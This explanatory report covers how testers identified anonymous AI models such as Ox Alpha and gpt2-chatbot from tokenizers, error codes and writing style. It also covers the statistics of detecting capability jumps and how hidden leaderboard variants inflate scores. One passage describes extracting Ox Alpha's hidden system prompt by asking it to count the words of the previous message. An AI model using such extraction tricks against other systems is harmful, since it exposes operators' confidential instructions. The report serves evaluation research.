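MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

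Here x and x′ are answers from the first service, y and y′ are answers from the second, and k scores how similar two texts are. If both services run the same model, answers from different services are about as similar as answers from the same service, and the result is close to zero. The result rises as the two sets of answers diverge. The tester then checks whether it is larger than random variation would usually produce.

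With an average of ten answers per question, the test typically detected an altered model about three times in four (its median power against various alterations was 77.4%). The team then tested 31 commercial services that claimed to run Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that did not match those of the models Meta had released.

This test can show that two models differ, but it doesn't identify the maker of either. It is most useful for a stealth model after the maker has been revealed. Users who saved enough answers from the anonymous period can then compare them with the released model's answers to find out whether the developer launched the same model it had tested.

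### Traces from the service

The strongest clues usually come from the computers that run the model. Message identifiers revealed the maker of Quasar Alpha, and a year earlier a rate-limit error had revealed gpt2-chatbot's link to OpenAI. A tester can also provoke an error by sending a request with a missing field or an impossible setting, then compare the service's error codes and wording with those of known companies.

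Such traces are strong evidence because a different company is unlikely to invent the same error numbers and explanatory text, and has little reason to copy them. Shared phrases are weaker evidence, since two models may pick them up from similar training data. As with gpt2-chatbot, the traces identify the service and not the model's creator. A platform can also remove them easily by replacing the original error with its own before the user sees it.

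### Every fingerprint needs a reference

All these methods compare an unknown model with known ones. They can't link a developer's first model to its maker because the company has no earlier model to compare it with. A new tokenizer also breaks the link to a developer's older models. The published accuracy figures mostly come from tests in which the right answer was among the candidates, so they overstate how well the methods would do on stealth models.

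Suppose a classifier is right 97% of the time about models from developers in its training data, but one stealth model in five comes from a developer outside that data. If the classifier must always name one of the developers it was trained on, it gets every model in that group wrong, and its overall accuracy falls to about 78%. A better classifier would sometimes answer "none of these", but it would need a rule for how different a model must be to get that answer. New models from familiar developers also differ from their predecessors, so any such rule will produce some mistakes.

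The list of possible makers is also getting longer. The Hindustan Times counted ByteDance, Alibaba and the Singapore-based internet company Sea among a growing number of firms that have launched models in 2026 without at first claiming them.

Token counts cannot separate two companies that use the same public tokenizer. If a company builds its model by further training another company's published model, the tokenizer and much of the style will point to the original developer. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) traces such derivatives using refusal vectors, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that separate the requests it refuses from the ones it answers. Computing these vectors requires access to the model's internals, which an anonymous test doesn't give.

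Published models help identify an unnamed one only if testers think to compare them. Xiaomi had already published other models in its MiMo series, so testers could have compared Hunter Alpha with those. But many people were waiting for DeepSeek's next model and took Hunter Alpha for it. By August, testers of Ox Alpha included MiMo among their comparisons.

### Ox Alpha, 20–26 August 2026

Ox Alpha appeared on 20 August on OpenRouter and in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. OpenCode promised a free week with almost unlimited use and said the provider could handle 100 trillion tokens a day. The model could take in about a million tokens at once. At its peak it processed more than 5 trillion tokens in a day, according to Netcraft's *Nobody Claimed Ox Alpha, So Its Impersonators Went Unchallenged*.

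Z.ai was an obvious candidate for the maker of Ox Alpha. It had tested GLM-5 under the name Pony Alpha in February, and it had released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, six days before Ox Alpha appeared. Testers could therefore compare Ox Alpha with a recent model from the company that had made it.

The developer of the web crawler Crawl4AI, who goes by unclecode, built modelprint, a tool that sends nine probes to an anonymous service and compares the responses with those of known models. Riley (2026), in *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha*, reported that Ox Alpha matched GLM-5.3 on six of the nine, including all four token-count comparisons. No other company's best candidate matched more than two of those four. Unclecode warned that matching fingerprints "prove shared infrastructure, not identity", because a company can run two different models on the same system.

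Community testers ran a larger comparison using 50 strings, which Tabbit summarised but did not repeat. Ox Alpha's token counts matched GLM-5.3's on all 50. Xiaomi's MiMo came next with 18 matches, followed by Google's Gemini with 11 and DeepSeek and Kimi with nine each. Testers also sent four video clips and found that Ox Alpha used as many tokens for each as GLM-5V-Turbo, an earlier Z.ai model that handles images and video. Four clips are a small sample, but the counts ranged from 296 to 1,064, so four exact matches would be a surprising coincidence.

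Error messages also pointed to Z.ai. Politis' *Το μυστήριο του Ox Alpha* reports that a deliberately faulty request returned an error with details of the provider's internal system that led to Z.ai. Tabbit listed two business codes, 1210 and 1214, in errors identical to those of Z.ai's public service. These errors were evidence against another company running a published GLM model on its own computers. The token counts would still have matched in that case, but the error codes would probably have been different.

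*Ox Alpha is GLM*, by the search-marketing company DEJAN, describes two further approaches. The first was to trick the model into naming its maker. Ox Alpha's system prompt told it to identify itself only as "ox-alpha", from an undisclosed organisation. DEJAN asked how many words were in the previous message, and the model copied out the hidden instructions in its visible reasoning while counting them. DEJAN then sent those instructions back as a user message. The model refused to take on what it called a false identity and replied that it was GLM, made by Z.ai.

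Gpt2-chatbot's answers named OpenAI as its maker, but they were repeating its instructions. Ox Alpha's answer named Z.ai, contrary to its instructions, so the name must have come from its training. That made it better evidence of the model's maker, though another company's model could give the same answer if it had been trained on answers from Z.ai's GLM models.

DEJAN's second approach used gzip, an ordinary program for compressing files. Compression works by storing repeated material once, so two similar texts take up less space together than two different ones. The normalised compression distance measures this:

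NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

One way to measure the distance between two texts is to compare their compressed sizes with the compressed size of the two joined together. If each text compresses to 1,000 bytes and the joined text to 1,300, the distance is 0.3. If the joined text compresses to 1,900 bytes, the distance is 0.9, which means the texts have little in common. DEJAN used this measure to compare Ox Alpha's writing with samples from known models, and the nearest samples again pointed to GLM.

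Not all of these results were independent. The 50 strings and modelprint's four token counts measured the same tokenizer, so their agreement mainly showed that nobody had made a mistake. The model's writing style and its answer about its identity could both have come from training on GLM's output. But the tokenizer, the error codes and the style all pointed to Z.ai, and each would have had to mislead people in a different way for that to be wrong.

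People became less confident over the first weekend. On 22 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *A free AI model is winning over developers* that Z.ai was the leading theory, but that another analysis of the tokenizer suggested Microsoft's MAI models. Andrew Curran, who follows the AI industry, said everyone had grown "less sure of anything" overnight. Others suspected Xiaomi, which had tested a model anonymously before. DEJAN wrote that many people suspected Google because several of its employees had suddenly begun posting vague hints. NDTV Profit's *Mystery Solved* reported that some users of Chinese social media were connecting the name Ox with a popular animated film.

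Overlapping vocabularies probably explain the disagreement about the tokenizer. Riley reported that one reading pointed to cl100k_base, an OpenAI encoding that would be an odd choice for a Chinese model. But Z.ai's researchers wrote in *ChatGLM* (2024) that they built GLM-4's vocabulary by adding their own Chinese and multilingual tokens to those of cl100k_base. If Ox Alpha inherited that vocabulary, a test using mostly English text and code could easily have pointed to OpenAI's encoding, and from there to OpenAI's partner Microsoft. Tests with Chinese text or GLM's own control markers would have distinguished GLM-4's vocabulary from cl100k_base.

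The hints from Google's employees were much weaker evidence than Sam Altman's early use of a gpt2-chatbot codename. Their posts were vague and came during a week of public excitement, so they could have been about anything, including the excitement itself.

On 26 August Z.ai confirmed that Ox Alpha was its model. Its post on X, *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash*, described a model with 320 billion parameters that uses 18 billion at a time, and said anyone could download it. Z.ai also said the preview had run entirely on Chinese AI chips, as Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026) reported. Users had correctly identified the company and the model family, but they could not have learned about the chips from the model's answers.

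Riley thought people had identified the maker more rigorously than they had measured the model. Ox Alpha had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the developer Ben Davis's early test on ten tasks from the software engineering benchmark DeepSWE. When he ran the full set, it was about level with GPT-5.6 Sol at a middle setting. That was still a good result for a model in Z.ai's cheaper Flash line, but users didn't know its price or its place in the product range, so they compared it with the best models available.

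### How often were the guesses right?

The table covers well-known anonymous tests from 2025 and 2026 whose developer later confirmed its role. A guess counts as right if the company outsiders named most often before the confirmation was the correct one, whether or not they named the correct product.

| Model | Platform | Appeared | Leading guess | Developer | Days to confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
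| Quasar Alpha | OpenRouter | 3 April 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI (GPT-4.1) | 11 |
| Nano Banana | LMArena | Early August 2025 | Unclear until Google employees dropped hints | Google | A few weeks |
| Pony Alpha | OpenRouter | 6 February 2026 | Z.ai | Z.ai (GLM-5) | 22 at most |
| Hunter Alpha | OpenRouter | 11 March 2026 | DeepSeek | Xiaomi (MiMo-V2-Pro) | About 7 |
| HappyHorse | A video leaderboard | April 2026 | Unclear | Alibaba | Some days |
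| Ox Alpha | OpenRouter and OpenCode | 20 August 2026 | Z.ai | Z.ai (GLM-5.3-Flash) | 6 |

The leading guess was right three times and wrong once, and two cases are undecided. Owl Alpha, which Politis lists as a model from the Chinese technology group Meituan, would be a third undecided case because it is unclear whom people suspected beforehand.

Four cases are too few to give a reliable success rate. A crowd that was right only half the time would still get at least three of four right 31% of the time. The sample also favours correct guesses, because famous models attract the most testers and a company that never claims its model can't confirm anyone's guess. Two of the three correct guesses were also not independent. They concerned the same company, which used similar tokenizers both times, and by August testers could remember Pony Alpha.

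The most common guess can also be right when most guesses are wrong. BestHub's *Inside GLM-5* summarises a tally of guesses about Pony Alpha's identity from the end of Z.ai's technical report on GLM-5. A quarter guessed Claude Sonnet 5, a fifth DeepSeek and a tenth Grok, which left about 45% for GLM-5. Z.ai presented this as proof that Chinese models could compete with the best, and it had an interest in reporting that people mistook its model for Claude. But if the tally is roughly accurate, most guesses were wrong, even though anyone could read the tokenizer comparison after two days.

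Technical evidence supported the three correct identifications: message identifiers for Quasar Alpha, token counts for Pony Alpha, and token counts and error codes for Ox Alpha. People seem to have connected Hunter Alpha with DeepSeek mainly because they were expecting a DeepSeek model. Expectations also helped identify Pony Alpha, since GLM-5 was due that month, but the developer then checked the tokenizer.

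The kind of evidence behind a new guess is therefore a better guide to its reliability than the overall record of past guesses. A tokenizer match with errors from the same company is strong evidence, while a theory based on style, a rumoured launch date or employees' jokes is much weaker, however many people repeat it.

### What did users agree to?

While people were trying to identify Ox Alpha, they were also sending it their code. OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* (2026) said that the provider kept users' prompts and the model's answers but did not use them for training. According to Riley, OpenCode also offered the model and advertised that its unnamed provider kept nothing. Both statements could have been true if the provider treated requests from the two platforms differently, but users had no way to check. After the reveal, OpenRouter added Z.ai's name to the page and repeated that the company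 had kept the prompts and did not train on them.

OpenRouter's general terms for stealth models were broader, covering training, evaluation and improvement. A later version, the *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026), dated 14 September, makes training depend on each model's listing. If the listing discloses training, the provider receives full logs and may use them to train, evaluate and improve that model. The logs carry a scrambled identifier instead of the user's name, and OpenRouter promises to prohibit the provider by contract from identifying the user.

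The September agreement is less clear about a model like Ox Alpha, whose listing rules out training. It allows OpenRouter to collect prompts and share them with the provider, but permits passing them on for evaluation and improvement only where the listing discloses training. The agreement doesn't say what a provider may do with prompts it keeps for other reasons.

Users must also have permission to submit whatever they send, and they may not include health, financial or other sensitive information. They receive free access in exchange for their data. Individual providers can add conditions, as in OpenRouter's *Clownfish Alpha Supplemental Terms*, which limit one model to users in the United States.

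The missing name was a serious problem for some users. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, saying that Zhipu was helping to modernise China's military through AI research. A programmer whose employer had rules about such companies could not apply them to an unnamed provider, and the technical evidence that the provider was Z.ai was scattered across social media and code repositories.

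The September agreement could also discourage people from trying to identify stealth models. It forbids users to reverse-engineer a stealth model, to extract data from it except where the terms allow, or to "publicly disseminate confidential technical information" about its performance. Because the agreement does not specify which information is confidential, a cautious tester at a large company might avoid counting tokens or publishing a benchmark score, even though both may well be acceptable.

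## How many games or votes does it take to see a jump?

Testers could link Ox Alpha to Z.ai by comparing token counts for a few dozen strings. Measuring the model's performance was harder, and the developer Ben Davis's first ten coding tasks made it look better than the full set did. One or two unusual traits can identify a model's maker, but detecting a jump requires enough results to rule out luck, and smaller jumps require more. The calculations in this section are the author's own unless a source is named, and each depends on the assumptions stated with it.

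### How soon could Master's streak rule out a human?

Suppose that the best human would win 75% of games against the opponents Master faced, that a superhuman program would win 99%, and that no game affects the next. A win is then 0.99/0.75 = 1.32 times as likely if the account belongs to the program. Each win therefore multiplies the odds on a program by 1.32:

odds after n wins = prior odds × 1.32ⁿ

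Suppose the prior odds, before the first game, were 1 to 1,000 that an account was a program, because nearly all strong accounts belong to people. A program becomes more likely than a person at the 25th straight win, which Master reached on 31 December, its third day at ten games a day. The probability that the account is a program passes 95% at the 36th win and 99% at the 42nd.

A reader who prefers other assumptions can find the number of straight wins needed for even odds here:

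| Best human's win rate | Prior odds 1 to 100 | Prior odds 1 to 1,000 | Prior odds 1 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 14 | 19 |
| 75% | 17 | 25 | 34 |
| 90% | 49 | 73 | 97 |

The human's win rate matters much more than the prior. If a human would win 75% of these games, somebody who starts out ten times as sceptical needs only eight or nine more wins. But if a human would win 90% of them, then at prior odds of 1 to 1,000 a human would still be more likely than a program after sixty straight wins. The program's win rate matters little, since lowering it from 99% to 95% raises the middle figure only from 25 to 30.

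It is hard to believe that a human would win 90% of games against Master's opponents, who included Ke Jie, Park Junghwan and other top-ranked players. Ali Jabarin was already sure after 20 wins that Master was a program. The odds were then still about 4 to 1 against a program under the 75% assumption, but 22 to 1 in favour under the 60% assumption. Jabarin had also watched the games, while the calculation uses only the results.

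A human who wins 75% of games loses 25 times as often as a program that wins 99%, so a single loss would have cancelled the evidence from nearly twelve wins that the player was a program.

The streak also did not show whether a program was playing alone or a person was copying a program's moves, or whether the program was new.

### What does a perfect record prove about strength?

A player who wins each game with probability p wins sixty in a row with probability p⁶⁰, which is below 5% if p is less than about 95%. Observers could therefore be 95% confident that Master's true win rate was above about 95%, equivalent to a lead of at least about 515 Elo points over its average opponent.

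This assumes the games were independent, but Master played some people several times. Counting only one game for each of its 44 opponents lowers the minimum win rate to 93% and the minimum lead to about 460 points, so Master was still clearly stronger than the professionals.

The record sets no upper limit on the program's strength. A program 600 points ahead of its opponents would win all sixty games about 15% of the time, one 1,000 points ahead 83% of the time, and one 1,500 points ahead 99% of the time. A perfect score is compatible with all three leads and is only slightly better evidence for 1,500 than for 1,000. Statisticians call this a ceiling effect. Once a player gets the maximum score, the test can't measure any further strength.

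Further straight wins raise the minimum lead slowly. It would take about 300 to establish a lead of at least 800 points, and about 1,700, or nearly six months at ten games a day, to establish at least 1,100. A harder test needs fewer games. If Master had given its opponents handicap stones until it began to lose, a few dozen games would have set both a lower and an upper limit on its strength.

Detecting a jump also requires showing that a program is better than the best public one, and beating professionals does not necessarily show that. The AlphaGo of March 2016 had beaten Lee Sedol 4–1. Together, those five games and Master's 60 contain one AlphaGo loss. Suppose that Lee and Master's opponents were equally strong and that the faster games made no difference. If the two versions of AlphaGo were equally good, the loss would have come in one of Lee's five games about 7.7% of the time (5/65),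 which narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. Lee was probably stronger than Master's average opponent, which weakens the comparison further. So wins and losses alone could not quite establish that Master was better than the AlphaGo the public already knew. Anyone who concluded that it was must also have relied on professionals' judgement of the moves.

### Why is a rating more informative than a win rate?

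AlphaStar's final version did lose games, so its record has no ceiling problem. It won 61 of 90, or 68%. To get a margin of error for a proportion like this, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed win rate, n is the number of games, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 61 wins in 90 games, the interval runs from about 58% to 77%. With 30 games per race, the intervals are much wider: 66–93% for Protoss and 42–75% for both Terran and Zerg.

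Win rate is a poor measure of strength on a ladder, even when it is known accurately. The three accounts that players found in July 2019 had won about 88% of their games, and Daub reported that they ended in Master league, one below Grandmaster. The final version was stronger but won only 68%, because it started near the level those accounts had reached and so faced better opponents from the first game.

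Battle.net pairs players with similar ratings, so each win leads to harder opponents. Any player who has reached the right level wins about half the time, whether that level is Bronze or Grandmaster. A high win rate mostly means that the player's rating is still below their skill.

The matchmaking rating also depends on the opponents' ratings. Those come from the opponents' own games against many other people, so 90 results were enough to place AlphaStar among about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. The placement relies on a formula that converts rating gaps into chances of winning. Vinyals and colleagues found that the formula's predictions closely matched actual win rates, both for AlphaStar and for humans rated above 6,000.

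A rating is still subject to the uncertainty in the results. If all 90 opponents had been equally strong, a win rate between 58% and 77% would put AlphaStar between 110 and 410 points above them. The 99.8% figure is less uncertain than this range suggests, because few players have ratings close to AlphaStar's.

Outsiders could do this calculation only for accounts they had identified. Once players had identified the July accounts, they could look up the match statistics on Blizzard's site, as Gong did. The final version played under several other names. Without those names, outsiders had no list of wins, losses or opponents from which to calculate a win rate or rating, and each opponent knew the result of only one game. Vinyals and colleagues published the replays and raw results with their paper, so outsiders could check the figures after the announcement.

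### How many votes does a chatbot need?

A jump on Chatbot Arena is usually much smaller than Master's lead over the professionals. A model with a 50-point lead wins only 57% of the votes in which the voter prefers one answer.

If every vote compares the new model with the best public one and votes are independent, detecting a 50-point lead takes about 380 decisive votes, and detecting a 100-point lead takes about 100. These figures are for a test with a 5% risk of finding a difference between two equal models and an 80% chance of detecting a real lead of the given size.

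Many votes are not decisive. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed blind votes cast on the site between May 2023 and August 2024. On pairs of models that never changed, voters picked a winner about 64% of the time; otherwise they chose a tie or said both answers were bad. The table allows for these indecisive votes, and its last column applies gpt2-chatbot's limit of eight messages a day, with one vote per message.

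| Lead in Elo points | Share of decisive votes won | Decisive votes needed | All votes needed | Days for one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 53% | 2,400 | 3,700 | 460 |
| 50 | 57% | 380 | 600 | 75 |
| 100 | 64% | 100 | 150 | 19 |
| 200 | 76% | 27 | 42 | 5 |

A single user could have detected only a lead of well over 200 points with the 24 messages available before gpt2-chatbot disappeared. Its successors were even harder to test alone, because a user who wanted to compare one with GPT-4 Turbo had to wait for the site to pair them.

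*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives similar numbers for a stricter standard, a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of decisive votes needed is roughly 2.63/δ², where δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%. For a 50-point lead, this is about 515 votes. Halving δ quadruples the number needed, so small improvements take many more votes to confirm.

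Most pairs of chatbots are easier to tell apart than this. Among Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, Lee found that the median difference was large enough to detect with 26 votes. But many of those pairs match a strong model against a weak one. A new model that might be the best has to be compared with the previous best, and the two are often close in strength.

These numbers also explain why testers disagreed about gpt2-chatbot. It did better than GPT-4 on all of Chase McCoy's coding prompts. Weights & Biases found the two models remarkably similar on simple and medium tasks, and guessed that gpt2-chatbot might be a compressed version of GPT-4. Both could have tested carefully, because a model that is 50 points better than its rival will win three or fewer of six prompts with clear winners about half the time.

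### Who has the votes?

Very few visitors come close to 380 votes. The log that Chen and colleagues used contains about 1.8 million battles from 491,867 voter identifiers, which LMSYS derived from network addresses. Each identifier averaged fewer than four battles in more than 15 months. Even the most active 1% averaged about 60 or 70 votes on the unchanged pairs. A community would need all the votes of about 160 average visitors to detect a 50-point lead, and every vote would have to compare the same two models.

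The platform collects that many votes quickly. In early August 2024, it recorded about 5,800 battles a day, so a model that appeared in a tenth of them would have had 600 votes in about a day. The platform also decides which models meet. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described a method that chooses the pairs expected to reduce uncertainty most. Singh and colleagues later found that the platform did not seem to follow this method in practice, though it could have.

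The platform can therefore detect a jump within days, and it tells the developer the rating. The public has to wait until the platform or the developer publishes it. LMSYS released the log of 1.8 million battles in August 2024, which was useful for research but too late for anyone trying to assess gpt2-chatbot in April.

Outsiders can collect some data themselves. Singh and colleagues automatically gathered about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025. The battles showed which unreleased models were being tested, but not the models' final scores. To estimate those scores, they would also have needed people to judge the answers.

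OpenRouter doesn't hold votes, so someone still has to decide which of a stealth model's responses are good. Outside testers who run a scored set of tasks, as Davis did with Ox Alpha, are better placed on OpenRouter than on Arena because they can choose the tasks and keep all the results.

### What if the votes are not independent?

These vote counts assume that votes are independent, which is the assumption most likely to make them too low. Two votes by the same person reflect the same tastes, and a news story can send thousands of people to the site with the same trick question. Lee notes that any such dependence makes a real difference harder to detect.

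Chen and colleagues estimated how fast voters were becoming more willing to reject both answers. When they allowed for events that affected all votes in a given week, the standard error rose from 0.07 to 0.18 percentage points a month, a loss of precision equivalent to discarding about 85% of the votes. If the same proportional increase applied to the choice of a winner, detecting a 50-point lead would take about 2,500 decisive votes instead of 380. That figure is probably too high, because the share of votes won by the stronger model was much steadier than the share rejecting both.

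Checking the results too often causes a different error. If someone tests two equal models, checks the tally five times at regular intervals, and stops as soon as the difference passes the 5% standard, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. People who post as soon as a mystery model has won a few rounds are informally doing the same thing.

Singh and colleagues measured the noise by submitting two identical copies of a model to Arena. The copies got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. That 17-point gap is the same size as GPT-4o's lead over Google's best model in August 2024. GPT-4o's margin of error was presumably narrower, because it had far more votes. But those votes were spread over many opponents, and a direct comparison would need about 3,300 decisive votes between the two models to reliably detect a lead that small.

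### Which prompts, and which qualities?

A vote count measures performance on the prompts that people sent. Visitors hunting for a mystery model send unusual ones, such as riddles, requests to draw a unicorn, and questions about who made the model. Chiang and colleagues partly protected the platform's ratings from such prompts by removing conversations that named models or companies, but individual testers had no such filter.

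The number of votes needed also depends on the kind of task. In about 18% of the well-sampled chat comparisons that Lee studied, the two models were within ten percentage points of an even split. The figure was 41% on BigCodeArena, a similar site where people compare working programs. This matters for stealth models because developers often offer them to programmers.

Extra votes reduce random error but not bias. If voters like a model's headings, length or friendly tone, it can win 57% of decisive votes without being any better at the tasks, and collecting ten thousand votes would only measure that preference more precisely. The bias can be as large as a whole jump. Coagulopath reported that GPT-4o lost about 50 points after an adjustment for style.

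An experiment by Singh and colleagues is stronger evidence that a model can improve specifically at winning votes. They trained versions of a model with different shares of Chatbot Arena data. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tasks. An outsider who saw only the Arena-style results would have taken this for a large jump.

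Blind votes between two answers are still fairly safe from rising expectations, an important advantage over people's general impressions. Chen and colleagues followed fourteen pairs of unchanged models and found that voters rejected both answers 15.5% of the time in 2023 and 23.3% in 2024. People had come to expect more, but in the 2024 votes, which made up most of the data, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. A post calling a mystery model amazing or disappointing, by contrast, depends on what its author was used to that month.

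### Better at one thing, or better in general?

All these methods can show that a system wins more often at the task being scored. Master's sixty wins were overwhelming evidence that it was strong at fast games of Go without a handicap, but they didn't show how it would do at any other task. Even within one game, a winning record is evidence only about the conditions the system played under. AlphaStar, for example, won ten straight games against professionals before MaNa beat the version that had to use the game's camera.

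A single number can't fully describe strength in StarCraft. Vinyals and colleagues compared the many versions of AlphaStar they had trained and found about three million cycles in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Nearly all of these cycles involved at least one version trained to find weaknesses in others. A rating averages over such match-ups, so a system's rating can rise even if it has become worse against a particular opponent.

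The problem is harder for chatbots because people use them for so many things. Suppose a new model leads Chatbot Arena by 100 points, with enough votes to leave no doubt about the lead. It may write clearer answers to everyday questions but be no better at week-long programming projects, which visitors can't set or judge in a few minutes. Whether that counts as a general advance depends on which abilities people include and how much weight they give each, and they would have to decide this before any votes could help. A voter who wants a good recipe and a programmer who wants an agent to maintain a large codebase could reasonably disagree about whether AI had advanced.

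## What happens when a developer secretly tests many versions?

The margin of error on a chatbot's rating is calculated as if the developer tested one model and published its score. Meta seems to have had 27 unreleased models on Chatbot Arena in the month before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, under names such as "kronus", "polus" and "deep-inertia". These were private variants, which a developer tests under code names and whose scores it need not publish. Singh and colleagues counted them for *The Leaderboard Illusion* and argued that a developer can climb the leaderboard by testing many variants and publishing only the best score.

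### Counting the code names

The study used about 2 million battles, in which visitors compared two models at a time, and audited 243 public models from 42 developers. Most of this data couldn't be used to count private variants, because the records LMArena released left out battles involving those variants. The team instead counted private variants in the battles its own script collected from the site between January and March 2025, at about 150 a day.

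In each battle, the script first asked both models who they were. It then asked an easy question, such as what the capital of England is, so that both would give the same answer, and it voted for a tie. The site revealed the two code names, and the script saved them with the models' answers. LMArena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so the script should not have affected the ratings.

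The team assigned a code-named model to a company if the model's responses consistently named that company as its maker. They attributed 27 variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon this way. In about 500 more battles from the site's separate leaderboard for models that handle images, they found another 16 from Meta, bringing its total to 43. They could not identify 14 other models.

The evidence was much stronger for some variants than for others. Kronus named Meta in 73 answers, but the team attributed unicorn-engine-4 to Meta on the basis of one. Several models that identified themselves as ChatGPT were LMArena's own experiments, which the team recognised from their code names. Two Nvidia models identified themselves as "Llama Nemotron" because Nvidia had built them from Meta's Llama. If another company had tested a modified Llama that didn't mention its new maker, the team would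 probably have counted it as Meta's. The count could also be too low, because the team left anonymous-engine-1 unidentified although the similarly named anonymous-engine-2 identified itself as Llama.

The figure of 27 is therefore a good estimate, but Meta has not confirmed it. Singh and colleagues published the code names with sample answers and invited developers to correct them. They acknowledged that their three-month study period fell just before the release of Llama 4, which helps explain why they counted more models from Meta than from any other developer.

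### Why the best score is usually too high

A rating combines a model's true strength with luck in the votes. Suppose a developer submits two identical models with a true rating of 1,300, and each is equally likely to score 1,290 or 1,310. The better score is 1,290 only if both models are unlucky, which happens one time in four, so the better score averages 1,305. With five identical models, the best score averages just over 1,309, about nine points above their true rating.

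For N identical models, Singh and colleagues estimated the average gain as:

gain ≈ σ × √(2 ln N)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the luck in one score, about 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The formula gives a gain of 17.7 points for the best of 50 models, but this approximation is too high when there are so few models. If luck follows a normal distribution, the true average gain is about 14 points for the best of 50 models and 13 for the best of 27.

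Real variants also differ in strength, so the team simulated that case too, but the paper reports the result inconsistently. Its summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points in the best score from testing 10 variants, while the main text and an appendix give a gain of about 50 from testing 20. These figures can't both describe the same simulation, because the best of 20 should beat the best of 10. The second is more credible, since it appears twice and fits the formula with a plausible spread between variants.

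Much of that larger gain is real. Suppose the true ratings of 50 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant receives 3,000 votes. The top score will be about 47 points above the average variant's true rating. About 43 of those points come from choosing a variant that voters really prefer, and about four come from luck. Singh and colleagues treated the whole gain as bias, which is too strong if the question is how well the released model wins votes. Their fairness argument is stronger, because a developer with many tries can finish above a competitor whose models are better on average but who submits only one.

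The team also tested this on the real site. The two identical copies that ended up 17 points apart were of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from the AI company Cohere, and four other models ranked between them. The team then submitted two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. That 38-point gap was slightly larger than chance would usually produce, so the two variants probably differed in their ability to win votes.

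### How many hidden variants can a lead survive?

The public usually doesn't know how many variants a developer tried, so it can't correct the developer's score for them. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, instead calculated how many hidden variants it would take to make a lead statistically unconvincing.

The effect of secretly testing many versions depends on how similar they are. Versions of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so a lucky choice of questions helps all of them. Testing 27 such versions therefore gives a developer fewer chances of an unusually high score than testing 27 unrelated models. In Yang and Chen's examples, 27 related versions were equivalent to 5 to 19 independent tries.

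They applied the method to Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, where every model answers the same questions. In one version of that leaderboard, the top model's lead remained statistically convincing if its developer was assumed to have tested 13 to 17 hidden variants, depending on how similar the variants were, but not 27. Of 394 leads between neighbouring models from different developers, 391 were too small to be statistically convincing even if no developer had hidden any variants.

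On Chatbot Arena, each variant gets its own prompts and voters, so chance errors in the scores of related variants are probably less correlated. Testing 27 variants might therefore be closer to making 27 independent tries. The calculation also assumes that the developer chose all its variants before seeing any results, so it doesn't apply if the developer used the first scores to train better ones.

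A developer can use private tests to improve at winning votes as well as to choose its best variant. When Cohere went from one private variant to three, the share of the site's prompts it could collect rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Old prompts are useful preparation for new votes because some recur. About 7% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January. In the team's training experiment, Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on Arena-style prompts, but its accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%.

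### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 and advertised a very high Chatbot Arena score. Singh and colleagues report that the model that emerged from the 27 variants ranked second on the leaderboard. But Meta attributed the score in its announcement to an "experimental chat version", which was different from the Maverick that people could download.

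The ranked version wrote long, decorated answers. According to Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, the model answered a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis but no simple reply. Surge AI said Arena's voters typically reward such answers, and that it disagreed with 52% of the 500 votes it checked. That percentage depends on its own reviewers' judgement, and the company benefits if developers lose faith in volunteers' votes.

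Meta said it experiments with many custom variants. LMArena replied that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the ranked version to appeal to voters. LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked about thirty places lower. That drop is too large to be luck. Voters had preferred the experimental version, but programmers could learn little from its score about the model they were downloading.

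Outsiders could discover the mismatch because Meta had published the other version's weights. If a company offers a model only through its own service, they have to compare saved answers instead.

### LMArena's reply

LMArena responded to *The Leaderboard Illusion* in posts on X and in a longer article. The two sides disagreed on these points:

| Issue | Singh and colleagues | LMArena |
|---|---|---|
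| Access | Only a few developers seemed to know they could test many variants | It tries to meet every developer's request, within its capacity |
| Openness | The policy was unstated | Its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 |
| Published scores | Developers pick the best variant and hide the rest | It publishes only the score of the model a developer releases |
| Effect on ratings | Picking the best score inflates the rating | Fresh votes make the bias vanish rapidly |
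| Remedy | Publish every score and limit the number of variants, perhaps to three at a time | Mark some scores as provisional and state that every developer may test several variants |

Both sides may be right about openness, since LMArena's policy did allow developers to test unreleased models anonymously, but Singh and colleagues objected to how many models a developer could test at once. LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone could test multiple variants, which suggests that the old policy had not made this clear. Large companies would benefit most from equal permission because they have more variants to test.

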